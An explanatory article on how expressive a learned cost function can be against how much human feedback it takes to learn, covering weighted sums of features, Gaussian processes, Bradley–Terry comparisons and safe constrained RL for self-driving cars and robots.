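# How expressive a learned cost function can be, and how much human feedback it takes to learn

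## Cost functions, kinds of feedback and the trade between them

A cost function assigns a number to each action a machine can take in each situation, and the program that controls the machine tries to keep the total low. For a self-driving car, the total has to reflect how long the trip takes and how dangerously the car drives. Travel time takes one line of code, but danger is much harder to write down. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes as examples, because a formula for them has to account for every nearby vehicle and pedestrian, and people differ on what counts as unsafe.

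Engineers have tried to write the formula anyway, with poor results. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined nine reward functions from published driving research (a reward function is a cost function with the sign reversed, so higher is better). One came from a racing video game and should be judged less strictly. They used each function to score two imaginary trips, one in which the car drives well and then crashes halfway, and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. Even the strictest function scored driving above staying parked for a car that, by the researchers' rough estimate, crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk American teenager.

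More careful rules fail in a different way, by penalising reasonable driving. A standard benchmark score for driving software gives zero for lane keeping to any car that stays more than half a metre off the lane's centre for over two seconds. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that good drivers often do this, for instance to pass a stopped vehicle with room to spare. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had people answer yes or no to whether the driving was reasonable for the scene in 10,732 stretches of human driving. The benchmark score ranked a reasonable stretch above an unreasonable one about 58% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. *DriveJudge* selected stretches that the rules scored badly, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary driving, but it does cover the hard cases where a safety score has to work.

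Alternatively, a program can infer the cost function from people's judgements. Every method that does this first fixes a set of cost functions to search, and this choice greatly affects what the program can learn and how many judgements it needs.

### The constrained decision problem

At each moment the car is in a state *s* (its position and speed, and those of everything around it) and takes an action *a* (steering, throttle, brake). A trajectory is the full record of states and actions on one trip, and a segment is an unbroken piece of that record. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Write r(s, a) for the reward of one step and c(s, a) for its cost. The car's designers then want the policy that solves

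maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ c_max

Here E is the average over random outcomes, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. This setting is usually called a constrained Markov decision process. Suppose c is 1 on every unsafe step and 0 otherwise, γ is 1, and the threshold c_max is 2. The car may then average at most two unsafe steps per trip. Since the limit applies to the average, a trip with ten unsafe steps is allowed if enough other trips have none. If c_max is 0, no unsafe steps are allowed.

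A designer could instead subtract danger from the reward, but would then have to decide how many minutes saved are worth one near miss. With a threshold, the designer sets the tolerable level of danger directly. Chirra and colleagues treat the reward and the threshold as known and only the cost as unknown. Much other work on human feedback learns a single reward that covers everything, and the mathematics is the same with the sign flipped.

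### Three candidate costs for the same car

A function class is the set of cost functions that a learning method can return. For example, a car's program might measure three features, or properties the cost may depend on: speed above the limit, distance from the lane's centre, and gap to the nearest vehicle.

One candidate cost is a weighted sum of the km/h over the speed limit, the metres off centre, and the metres by which the gap falls short of a safe distance. The class consists of one cost for each choice of the three weights. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used a formula of this kind and adjusted it by trial and error.

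Another candidate is a smooth curve with no set formula, required only to give similar situations similar costs. The Lipschitz version limits how fast the cost can change, and the curve can take any shape within that limit. If the limit is 0.05 per metre of gap, and the cost at a 10-metre gap is 0.2, then the cost at 12 metres lies between 0.1 and 0.3, other things equal.

The last candidate is an arbitrary table. A table that divides speed into 20 bands, lane position into 10 and gap into 20 has 4,000 cells, each with its own value. It can represent a 10-metre gap as safe, an 11-metre gap as unsafe and a 12-metre gap as safe again, so a program that knows one cell's value can't infer the values of its neighbours.

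Expressiveness is the number of different costs that a class contains or can closely approximate. A table with fine enough cells can closely approximate any weighted sum or smooth curve of the same features, but few tables resemble a weighted sum. The features limit all three classes. If no feature records that a stopped van blocks the lane, even the table must assign the same cost to steering around the van as to drifting out of the lane on an empty road.

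### What people do to give feedback

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines six kinds of feedback. The list here merges the paper's two kinds of statement about features into one. It also separates safe/unsafe labels from ratings, because they lead to different learning methods.

| Kind | What the person does | With the car |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Performs the task | Drives the route |
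| Comparison | Looks at two trajectories or segments and picks the better one | Chooses between two overtakes |
| Rating | Gives one trajectory or segment a number on a scale | Scores a lane change 7 out of 10 |
| Correction | Turns what the machine did into something better | Steers further from a cyclist than the car had planned |
| Safe/unsafe label | Marks a segment as safe or unsafe | Marks ten seconds of merging as unsafe |
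| Statement about features | Judges a property, or says which of two matters more | Says that passing within a metre of a cyclist is bad |

Other kinds of human feedback include emergency stops and facial reactions, both covered in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) uses nine dimensions to classify the feedback found in 141 papers.

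A single answer can take a rater considerable work. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) at the self-driving company Waymo asked trained raters to pick three possible paths for the next five seconds of a difficult scene. Each path starts with 10 points. A rater deducts 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency, and can deduct more when several faults coincide. Song and colleagues chose comparisons instead, arguing that there is no accepted scale for grading things like a small lane offset when passing a stopped vehicle. For safe/unsafe labels, Chirra and colleagues have the evaluator watch the whole trajectory and then label each segment, marking it unsafe if it contains even one unsafe moment. They expect looser instructions, such as letting evaluators use their own judgement, to produce less consistent labels.

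### Reward-rational choice and the Bradley–Terry formula

To learn from any of this, a program needs a model of how a person's answer depends on the cost the person has in mind. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, gave one that covers most kinds of feedback. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, where each option stands for some behaviour of the machine. The probability that the person picks option c is

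P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for and the sum runs over all the options c′. The number β measures how reliably the person picks well. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the person almost always takes the best one. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from a modest assumption, that people on average get within some fixed margin of the best available reward, by taking the most spread-out distribution that satisfies it.

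Several kinds of feedback can be treated as a choice among options. In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories on the screen. In a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the person could have driven, which nobody lists. A push on the steering wheel is a choice among all the pushes the person could have given, and the program has to work out the path each would have led to. In an emergency stop, the person chooses to have the car stand still rather than carry on. Jeon and colleagues warn that a program may infer a worse reward if it guesses the unseen options wrongly.

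Researchers often model ratings and safe/unsafe labels differently. Metz and colleagues fit the predicted reward of a segment as closely as possible to the person's rating. Chirra and colleagues assign each step a probability of being safe and multiply these probabilities across the segment.

With only two options the formula becomes simple. The probability of picking option 1 is exp(βr₁) / (exp(βr₁) + exp(βr₂)). Dividing top and bottom by exp(βr₁) gives

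P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. In terms of cost, r₁ − r₂ becomes c₂ − c₁. If one overtake has a total cost of 2 and another 3.5, a person with β = 1 picks the first with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 82%. With β = 0.2 the probability falls to 57%, and with β = 3 it rises to 99%. To learn the cost function, the program searches the function class for the one that makes people's actual answers most probable.

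The Bradley–Terry model is convenient but somewhat crude. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods still treat β as one fixed number for the overall noise in people's answers. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that this can leave the model unable to fit people's choices. Suppose a person picks A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. Bradley–Terry then implies that they pick A over C 88% of the time. If they pay less attention to that last pair and pick A only 73% of the time, no assignment of rewards to A, B and C fits all three figures. If they pay equally little attention to every pair, the model still fits, but the rewards all shrink by the same factor.

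### What a larger class demands of feedback

A small class excludes most cost functions before anyone has answered a question, so people's answers have fewer left to rule out than they would in a large class. When the cost is a weighted sum, each set of weights is a point in a space, and Jeon and colleagues show that a comparison divides this space in two along a plane. If the person never errs, every set of weights on the side that contradicts their answer is ruled out.

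Counting gives a feel for the difference. Suppose it is enough to know each of the three weights to one part in a hundred. That leaves a million candidates. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the candidates, and twenty halvings bring a million down to one. Now take the table and let each of its 4,000 cells be simply safe or unsafe. There are 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ such tables, and no choice of yes-or-no questions, however clever, can guarantee to find the right one in fewer than 4,000 answers. (For classes with infinitely many members, theorists use other measures, among them the eluder dimension, which bounds how often past labels can fail to predict the next one.)

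The drawback of the small class is that the true cost may lie outside it, and then no number of answers is enough to learn it. Suppose the car has a fourth feature that records whether a stopped van blocks the lane. A weighted sum can add or subtract a fixed amount whenever there is a van, but it still applies the full penalty for every metre off centre. A table, unlike a weighted sum, can waive the lane-keeping penalty for that scene only.

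Sun and colleagues enlarged the class by keeping the benchmark's seven rules and fine-tuning a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to decide which rules should count in a given scene. The share of correctly ranked pairs rose from about 58% to 79%. A plain supervised classifier, which was free to depart from the rules, reached only 58%, so that freedom was evidently not enough in this test. Keeping the rules as building blocks seems to have helped a great deal, but the comparison is not clean, because earlier training had already given the vision-language model a good deal of knowledge about roads.

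### Queries, minutes and errors

Human feedback can be measured by the number of queries, the minutes a person spends on each query, and the error rate, and a method can do well on one measure and badly on another. A query is one request for a label, and most papers report the number of queries. The error rate is the share of answers that do not match what the person wants.

Wrong answers increase the number of queries needed. If a person answers wrongly at random 10% of the time, each yes-or-no answer carries about 0.53 times as much information as an error-free one, so the twenty questions above become about 38. Metz and colleagues report that Christiano and colleagues assumed the same constant 10% error rate in their 2017 work on learning from comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, errors fall mostly on close pairs, which is more plausible. Systematic errors are worse than random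 ones, because further queries to the same people repeat them. For example, Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that people who judge text favour an assertive answer over a factually correct one.

Improving on one measure often means doing worse on another. Some methods reduce the number of queries by asking about the pairs whose answers the program is least able to predict. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that under Bradley–Terry these are the pairs closest in reward, which are also the hardest for a person to judge, so human time and errors are likely to increase. Comparisons are generally easier to give than ratings, but each one carries little information. With safe/unsafe labels, using short segments locates the danger more precisely, but Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that it requires more work from the evaluator. In one of their experiments, the method needed about 1,950 queries,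 but a script that had access to the true cost answered all of them, so the experiment did not measure human time or errors.

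## The case for a weighted sum of known features

People who drive well can usually list what they are trading off. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) listed a safe distance from the car ahead, the kerb and pedestrians, a reasonable speed, few lane changes and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Both could drive, but neither believed they could say exactly how much each feature should count. So they proposed that experts supply the features and a program learn only the weights.

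Once the list of features is fixed, the only unknowns in the cost are a handful of weights, which take few answers to learn. An engineer can also read the weights and notice a strange one before the car goes on the road. Weighted sums are also mathematically simple enough that the remaining error can be bounded. Biyik, Huynh and colleagues, who prefer a freer class, acknowledge in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* that less structured reward functions need a tremendous amount of data when a program learns them from demonstrations.

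### Matching the demonstrator's averages

Abbeel and Ng worked with rewards rather than costs. The reward of a state s is w · φ(s), which is short for w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s), where φ₁ to φₖ are the features, each between 0 and 1, and w₁ to wₖ are the weights. Because this is a plain sum, the total reward that a policy π can expect is w · μ(π), where

μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

is the policy's average discounted total for each feature. For a car, μ records things like how much time it spends in each lane and how often it collides. Two policies with the same μ earn the same total reward whatever the weights are. A program that reproduces the demonstrator's μ therefore does as well as the demonstrator without ever learning what the demonstrator wanted. If it misses by a distance ε, it loses at most ε in total reward, provided the sizes of the weights add up to no more than 1.

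The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. Each pass of its loop finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, works out the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. The loop ends once the widest margin is ε or less. At that point, whatever the true weights are, some policy in the collection performs within ε of the demonstrator. The designer can then pick a policy by hand, or the program can choose among them at random in proportions that bring the feature averages close to the demonstrator's.

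Abbeel and Ng proved that 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough for this to work with probability 1 − δ. The formula contains the number of features k but not the number of states, so a large world doesn't require more demonstrations if a short list of features describes it. In a test on a grid of 16,384 cells with 64 features, the program came close to the expert's performance after far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied the expert's actions directly.

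Abbeel and Ng also built a highway simulator, and one of them drove in it for two minutes in each of five styles. In one style, the aim was to hit as many cars as possible, and the learned policy averaged 0.133 on the collision feature, against 0.117 for the human. For the careful style, the learned weights were negative for collisions and for leaving the road, and highest for the right-hand lane. Abbeel and Ng judged by eye how closely the policies matched the human's driving and chose each final policy by inspection, so the results show that the method can work but give little evidence of how reliably it does.

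### Weights that an engineer can read

Abbeel and Ng acknowledged that a learner can match the averages without finding the true weights. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) showed in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if every weight is zero, all behaviour is equally good, so zero weights are consistent with any demonstration. They also showed that many different mixtures of policies produce the same averages. This ambiguity hardly matters to someone who only wants to copy the behaviour, but it is a serious defect for someone who wants to interpret the weights.

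Their solution starts from all the probability distributions over paths that match the demonstrator's average features, and takes the most spread-out one, which has the highest entropy. In that distribution the probability of a path is

P(path) = exp(w · f) / Z

where f holds the path's total for each feature and Z is the sum of exp(w · f) over all possible paths. This is the formula for reward-rational choice with β set to 1 and every path as an option. To find the weights, the program compares the average features that its current weights predict with those in the data, and moves each weight by the difference. If drivers make fewer hard left turns than it predicts, the weight on hard left turns goes down. When actions have certain outcomes, as in choosing a route on a map, the search has no false peaks to get stuck on.

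Ziebart and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of features to the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, but 22 features described any route through it: the miles on roads of each type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of each kind of turn. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips, or about 1,850, and tested on the other 7,403. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for predicting the fastest route.

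The learned weights convert into seconds. For example, each road segment adds a fixed 1.4 seconds, which penalizes routes made up of many short streets. Anyone who knows the city can check whether such figures are sensible, and few other classes of cost function allow that. However, the other learned models that Ziebart and colleagues compared were also weighted sums, so the experiment could not measure how much accuracy a richer class would have gained.

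### How a comparison cuts the space of weights

Demonstrations aren't always available, because few people can steer a robot arm with many joints through a smooth motion. People also don't always want a machine to act as they do. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) cites an earlier study in which people thought they wanted a self-driving car to drive like them, but actually wanted a more defensive one. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses comparisons instead of demonstrations, and has the program choose which pair of trajectories to show.

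Suppose the cost depends on two features, the distance in metres from the lane's centre (weight w₁) and the number of metres by which the gap falls short of a safe distance (weight w₂). Overtake A is 1 metre off centre and its gap is 3 metres short. Overtake B is 2 metres off centre and its gap is 1 metre short. If someone prefers A, its cost must be lower, so w₁ + 3w₂ < 2w₁ + w₂, which gives w₁ > 2w₂. From this one answer, we learn that the person considers a metre off centre worse than two metres of missing gap.

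In general, a person prefers A to B when w · (φ(B) − φ(A)) > 0, where φ now stands for a whole trajectory's features. The weights that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, which is the half of the weight space on one side of a plane through the origin. Each further answer adds another half-space, and the true weights must lie in the region they all share.

Multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change which options are preferred, so the program only has to find the direction of the weights. With two features, that direction is an angle between 0 and 360 degrees. The first answer leaves a range of 180 degrees. If each later question halves the remaining range, the next three answers leave 90, 45 and 22.5 degrees, and ten answers in total leave 360/2¹⁰, or about 0.35 degrees. If the engineers know from the start that both features are bad, the search begins with 90 degrees and reaches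 the same precision in eight answers.

Most of this speed comes from choosing the questions well. Once the range is down to 10 degrees, a line at a random angle passes through it only one time in eighteen, and the other seventeen times the answer is already certain. Sadigh and colleagues therefore have the program look for the pair of trajectories whose answer will remove the most volume from the space of weights. The program calculates how much each of the two possible answers would remove and picks the pair for which the smaller amount is largest, so that either answer is informative (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018, *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*).

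### More features and wrong answers

Each extra feature adds another angle to find, which takes roughly ten more perfect answers at the same precision. A cost with four features therefore needs about 30 answers, and the taxi drivers' cost, with 22 features, needs about 210. These figures assume that the program can always find a question that halves the remaining possibilities, but there may be no pair of drivable trajectories that does so. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, consider comparisons very inefficient for learning a function with many dimensions, and combine them with demonstrations.

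Noise increases the number of questions needed. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, the ten questions of the two-feature example become about nineteen. Under the Bradley–Terry model, answers get noisier as learning goes on, because a question that halves a narrow range compares two trajectories of nearly equal cost. Suppose the range has narrowed to 2 degrees, the weights have length 1, the two trajectories' features differ by 1 unit in total, and β is 1. The person then picks the better trajectory at most 50.4% of the time. The first few halvings therefore take few answers, but halving a range this narrow takes well over 10,000. By then, though, the remaining weights usually lead to almost the same driving.

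If a program cuts away half the space of possible weights after every answer, one wrong answer can permanently remove the true weights. Sadigh and colleagues instead make weights that disagree with an answer less probable, without ruling them out. This may not be enough, as *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) reports that methods of this family, including Sadigh and colleagues' method, are highly vulnerable to false answers because they aren't designed to guard against them.

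Bıyık and Sadigh tested the approach on ten people, who each answered 150 questions about simulated driving and 150 about a robot tossing a ball. Each task had four features. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible steering at a fixed speed, and about 100 for reasonable tossing. Those numbers roughly match the arithmetic, but the researchers decided what counted as sensible, and no one knows the participants' true weights.

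Waiting time also mattered. In the driving task, the original method took 79 seconds to compute each question. Choosing ten questions at once cut this to about 5 seconds per question, but more questions were needed because the program could not use the first answer in a batch to choose the second.

The study also shows that readable weights can reveal unusual preferences, which a company would want to know about before building them into a car. Eight of the ten people had similar driving preferences, but the other two stood out in the learned weights. One preferred a collision to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed.

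### Linear costs with a safety limit

Comparing two overtakes shows which is more dangerous, but not whether either is safe enough. To keep a cost below a threshold, a program needs feedback about the cost itself. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021) assume the program receives a slightly noisy measurement of the cost after every action. The cost is a weighted sum with unknown weights, and it must stay under the threshold at every step, which is stricter than the usual constraint on average cost.

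The program keeps the set of all weights that fit the measurements so far. For each action, it computes the highest cost that any of these weights would give, and it chooses only among actions whose highest cost is under the threshold. It must start with one known safe action in every state, and there must be intermediate actions so that it can move away from the safe action gradually. As measurements accumulate, the set of weights shrinks and more actions become available.

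Linearity is essential here because measuring one action narrows the range of possible weights, and the weights determine the cost of every other action, including ones the car has never tried. If the costs were an arbitrary table, with a separate entry for each action, the car could never safely switch from its initial action.

Amani and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the program never exceeds the threshold, and that its average shortfall in reward against the best safe policy shrinks towards zero. The shortfall depends on how far the known safe action's cost is below the threshold, through a factor of 2H/(τ − τ₀) + 1, where H is the number of steps in an episode, τ the threshold and τ₀ the cost of the safe action. With three steps and a threshold of 0.5, the factor is 16 if the safe action costs 0.1 and 61 if it costs 0.4. A simulation with the same number of steps and the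 same threshold produced no violations in 10,000 episodes, but it used 30,000 cost measurements, which is too many for a person to supply, though a sensor could.

In *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022) studied a case closer to human feedback. A bandit is a problem in which a program repeatedly picks one option from a set and sees a noisy result. Here, a car maker has a fixed set of driving controllers and knows how fast each one is, but has to ask people whether each one is safe and comfortable. Since the trials take place in a simulator, the program may try unsafe controllers as long as its final choice is safe.

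The algorithm asks only about controllers that could still be the best safe one. It drops a controller once the answers show with enough confidence that it is unsafe, or once it has found a faster safe one. In one artificial test, adding irrelevant features did not raise the number of questions it asked, whereas methods that reduced uncertainty evenly needed more and more. In the worst case, the number of questions grows in proportion to d/C², where d is the number of features and C is the distance between the threshold and the option closest to it. A controller ten times closer to the threshold can therefore take a hundred times as many answers to classify.

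In a driving simulation with yes-or-no feedback, the algorithm needed about 100,000 answers to guarantee the right choice. About 1,000 were enough when Lindner and colleagues replaced the theoretical error margins with narrower ones tuned by hand. This gave up the guarantee, but the algorithm still chose correctly every time if the margins were above a certain width. The claim that linear costs need few labels is therefore much stronger when no guarantee is required. Even 1,000 is many more than Bıyık and Sadigh's 70, although picking the single best safe controller is harder than steering sensibly.

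The same simulation supports keeping the learned cost as a limit instead of subtracting it from the reward as a penalty. When three vehicles blocked the road, the car with the penalty tried to drive through them to keep up its speed, while the car with the limit stopped. When the goal changed to pulling over on the right, the old penalty was too strong for the car to do so, but the limit needed no adjustment.

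### What "linear" leaves open

A weighted sum is linear in the weights, but the features can be any functions, so how expressive it is depends on the features chosen. In their highway simulator, Abbeel and Ng split the distance to the nearest car into ten features instead of entering it as one number. There was one feature for each car length from seven behind to two ahead, switched on only at that distance. The learned cost was still a weighted sum, but it could rise and fall with distance in any pattern.

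With enough features, a weighted sum can represent anything the table can. If each of the table's 4,000 cells has its own feature, equal to 1 when the car is in that cell and 0 otherwise, the weighted sum is just the weight of the current cell, so suitable weights can reproduce any table. Abbeel and Ng note that fully general rewards can be learned with one feature for every state and action. Historically, the table came first. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an account of inverse reinforcement learning (inferring rewards from behaviour), describes an early method by Ng and Russell that stores a separate reward for every state, and a later version that replaces these rewards with a weighted sum of features.

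A weighted sum of features saves labels only when the list of features is short, and a list is short because somebody has decided that no other features matter. Abbeel and Ng's formula requires about 3,300 times as many demonstrations for 4,000 features as for three, with a 5% chance of failure allowed in both cases.

### Features that nobody listed

The main objection to the linear position is that the features are chosen before any feedback and may be the wrong ones. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) counts this among the basic difficulties of the field. The features must cover everything the expert cares about and also distinguish between those things, which is hard in practice. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) found that adding one feature learned by a neural network to the hand-written ones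 improved predictions of people's choices in a driving task.

Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward differs only slightly from a weighted sum of known features in every state, their method's loss in performance is at most proportional to the largest difference. This is reassuring if the missing features matter a little everywhere. It is much less reassuring if one matters enormously in a few states, such as a child standing between parked cars, because the guarantee depends on the worst state, which in safety work is often one that nobody anticipated.

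A weighted sum can fail even when it includes every relevant feature, because the effect of one feature may depend on another. Suppose an off-road vehicle plans its route on a terrain map showing slope and loose gravel. Gravel is harmless on flat ground and dangerous on a slope, but a weighted sum adds the same penalty for it everywhere. (A weighted sum also does poorly on a mini-golf task that Bıyık and others gave a robot, where eight targets carry different rewards.) An engineer who notices the problem can add slope times gravel as a third feature, and the cost is again a weighted sum. But 22 features form 231 such pairs, and including them all would multiply the number of weights by more than ten.

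Arora and Doshi describe a method called learning to search that changes the cost function directly. It compares the route planned from the current cost map with the demonstrator's route. It then raises the cost where the planned route departs from the demonstrator's, lowers it along the demonstrator's route, and extends these changes to the rest of the feature space. This can help with slope and gravel, but the program can still use only the features it was given.

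Defenders of the linear class can reply that people know more than a comparison lets them express. Basu and colleagues had a program ask a person which of two trajectories they preferred, and then which feature was most responsible for that preference. They model the second answer much like the first, so a person is more likely to name a feature when it differs more between the trajectories and when its weight is larger. With seven features, an error-free answer to the second question carries up to 2.8 times as much information as a yes-or-no answer.

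Ten people trained a simulated car both ways, with 20 questions of each type, and then judged the two results on new roads. They chose the car trained with feature questions 74% of the time. However, each feature question requires two answers, so the two methods did not take equal effort.

In a small pilot, people also made more consistent comparisons when the comparisons came with feature questions, with an estimated β of 5.65, against 1.6 for comparisons alone. Basu and colleagues suspect that this is partly because their program picked pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to judge. In simulation, allowing "I don't know" as an answer to the feature question also helped.

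Feature questions make learning the weights faster, but they only partly address the main objection. People choose from the designer's list, so if someone disliked an overtake because of a cyclist and no feature records cyclists, they have to name something else or say "I don't know". An engineer might notice from a run of such answers that something is missing, though Basu and colleagues did not test this. The questions also require features that people can understand. Hand-written features usually meet this requirement, but those inside a neural network often don't.

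## The case for assuming only smoothness

A weighted sum misjudges gravel on a slope unless an engineer has thought to include the product of the two features. To avoid guessing at such combinations, the engineer can keep the list of features, drop the formula, and assume only that similar situations have similar costs. If a person marks gravel on a 20-degree slope as dangerous, gravel on a 19-degree slope is probably dangerous too, but we learn little about gravel on flat ground.

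The program also measures its uncertainty, which is small near situations people have judged and grows with distance from them. For safety, this may matter as much as the flexibility, because a car can avoid situations whose cost it can't yet predict.

### How a Gaussian process represents a cost

The usual tool is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. It starts from a kernel, which is a formula for how similar two situations are. A common choice is

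k(x, x′) = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where d is the distance between the features of x and x′, and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. Suppose the only feature is the gap to the car ahead, and ℓ is 4 metres. Gaps of 10 and 12 metres then have a similarity of 0.88, and gaps of 10 and 22 metres have a similarity of 0.01.

The prior describes the cost before any feedback. The costs at any set of gaps follow a joint normal distribution, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the kernel gives the correlation between each pair. A cost of 0 is therefore an average one. Since the costs at 10 and 12 metres have a correlation of 0.88, a function that is very low at one and very high at the other is improbable. A longer length scale makes the probable functions smoother.

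Suppose someone measures the cost at a 10-metre gap and gets exactly 0.8. The estimate at any other gap becomes 0.8 times that gap's similarity to 10 metres, and its variance falls from 1 to 1 minus the square of that similarity.

| Gap | Similarity to 10 m | Estimated cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 12 m | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 14 m | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
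| 22 m | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

At 22 metres, the program is back to knowing almost nothing. With many noisy measurements, the same update becomes

estimate = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

where y lists the measurements, K holds the similarities between the measured situations, k(x) holds their similarities to the new situation x, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. The measurements y appear in the estimate but not in the variance. With a fixed kernel, the program is therefore exactly as confident after a surprising measurement as after an expected one, which is a weakness when costs can jump.

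### Learning from comparisons

People rarely supply costs as exact numbers, so Biyik and colleagues fit the Gaussian process to comparisons. They work with rewards, and give the probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B as

P(A over B) = Φ((f(A) − f(B)) / √2σ)

Here f is the unknown reward, σ sets the noise in the answers, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Φ has nearly the same S shape as the Bradley–Terry curve. Each answer multiplies the prior by one such factor. If the person prefers A to B, the estimated reward rises at A and everything similar to it, and falls around B.

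The product is no longer an exact Gaussian process, so Biyik and colleagues replace it with a Gaussian process centred on the most probable reward function, with a spread that matches how sharply the probability falls from that peak. They also set the reward to zero at one arbitrary point, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change any comparison.

The program asks about the pair of trajectories whose comparison would give it the most information. It calculates how unpredictable the person's answer is now, and subtracts how unpredictable it would still be if their reward function were known. If the program already knows that two overtakes are equally good, the person will choose more or less at random, so the answer gives no information. If the two overtakes differ greatly but the program has no idea which is better, the person can answer easily and the answer gives up to one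 bit. This partly answers Kaufmann and colleagues' worry that the most useful comparisons are also the hardest for people. The same rule works when the reward function is a weighted sum.

### Mini-golf with eight targets

Biyik and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a robot that played a kind of mini-golf. Each person gave eight targets different scores, from 2 to 9. The robot had no information about the scores or the targets' locations. It controlled only the speed and angle of its shot, which were also the only two features of the reward.

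Each person answered 50 comparisons. Fifteen trained a Gaussian process and 15 trained a weighted sum, with each model used to select its own questions. Another 15 trained a Gaussian process on random questions, and the last five tested the predictions of all three models. The robot then played the best shot according to each learned reward, and the person rated the shots from 1 to 9.

| Method | Share of test answers predicted | Average rating of the shot |
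|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum, chosen questions | 0.62 | 3.4 |

The weighted sum did badly because it can't represent a preference for a target in the middle. Its reward is w₁ × speed + w₂ × angle. If w₂ is positive, aiming further to the right always increases the reward, so the best shot goes as far right as the robot can aim. If w₂ is negative, the best shot goes as far left as possible, and if w₂ is zero, every angle is equally good. Speed works the same way. The best shot therefore lies at a corner of the robot's range, and asking more questions can't change that. The weighted sum occasionally got a high rating when someone's favourite target happened to be near the edge.

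A weighted sum would work with better features. Biyik and colleagues mention using the distance to each target, though somebody would then have to tell the robot where the targets are. So the study compares a flexible reward with a weighted sum of poorly suited features. That is a fair test for an engineer who has only raw measurements, but it provides little evidence about weighted sums of good features.

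The accuracies also rest on only 50 test answers, five per person, so 0.74 and 0.62 represent 37 and 31 correct predictions. The ratings are stronger evidence. The Gaussian process with random questions predicted no better than the weighted sum, which suggests that with so few answers, flexibility helps prediction only if the program picks its questions well.

Simulations by the same researchers show that this flexibility can slow learning. They used a driving task with four features and had a program answer the questions. When the true reward was a weighted sum, the linear method learned faster, although the Gaussian process eventually matched it. The Gaussian process did better when the true reward was a quadratic function.

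### Fitting a smooth reward to demonstrations

Demonstrations are harder to use because they contain actions but no rewards. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun treat the rewards in a limited set of situations as unknowns. The program starts with a guess at these rewards and uses the kernel to estimate the reward everywhere else. It then calculates how probable the demonstrator's actions are under the maximum-entropy formula of Ziebart and colleagues. It adjusts the guess to make those actions more probable, while the Gaussian process prior penalizes rewards that vary more than the kernel makes likely.

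The kernel here has a weight for each feature, and the program also learns these weights. A feature with a weight near zero has almost no effect on the distance between situations, so the program can ignore features that don't matter.

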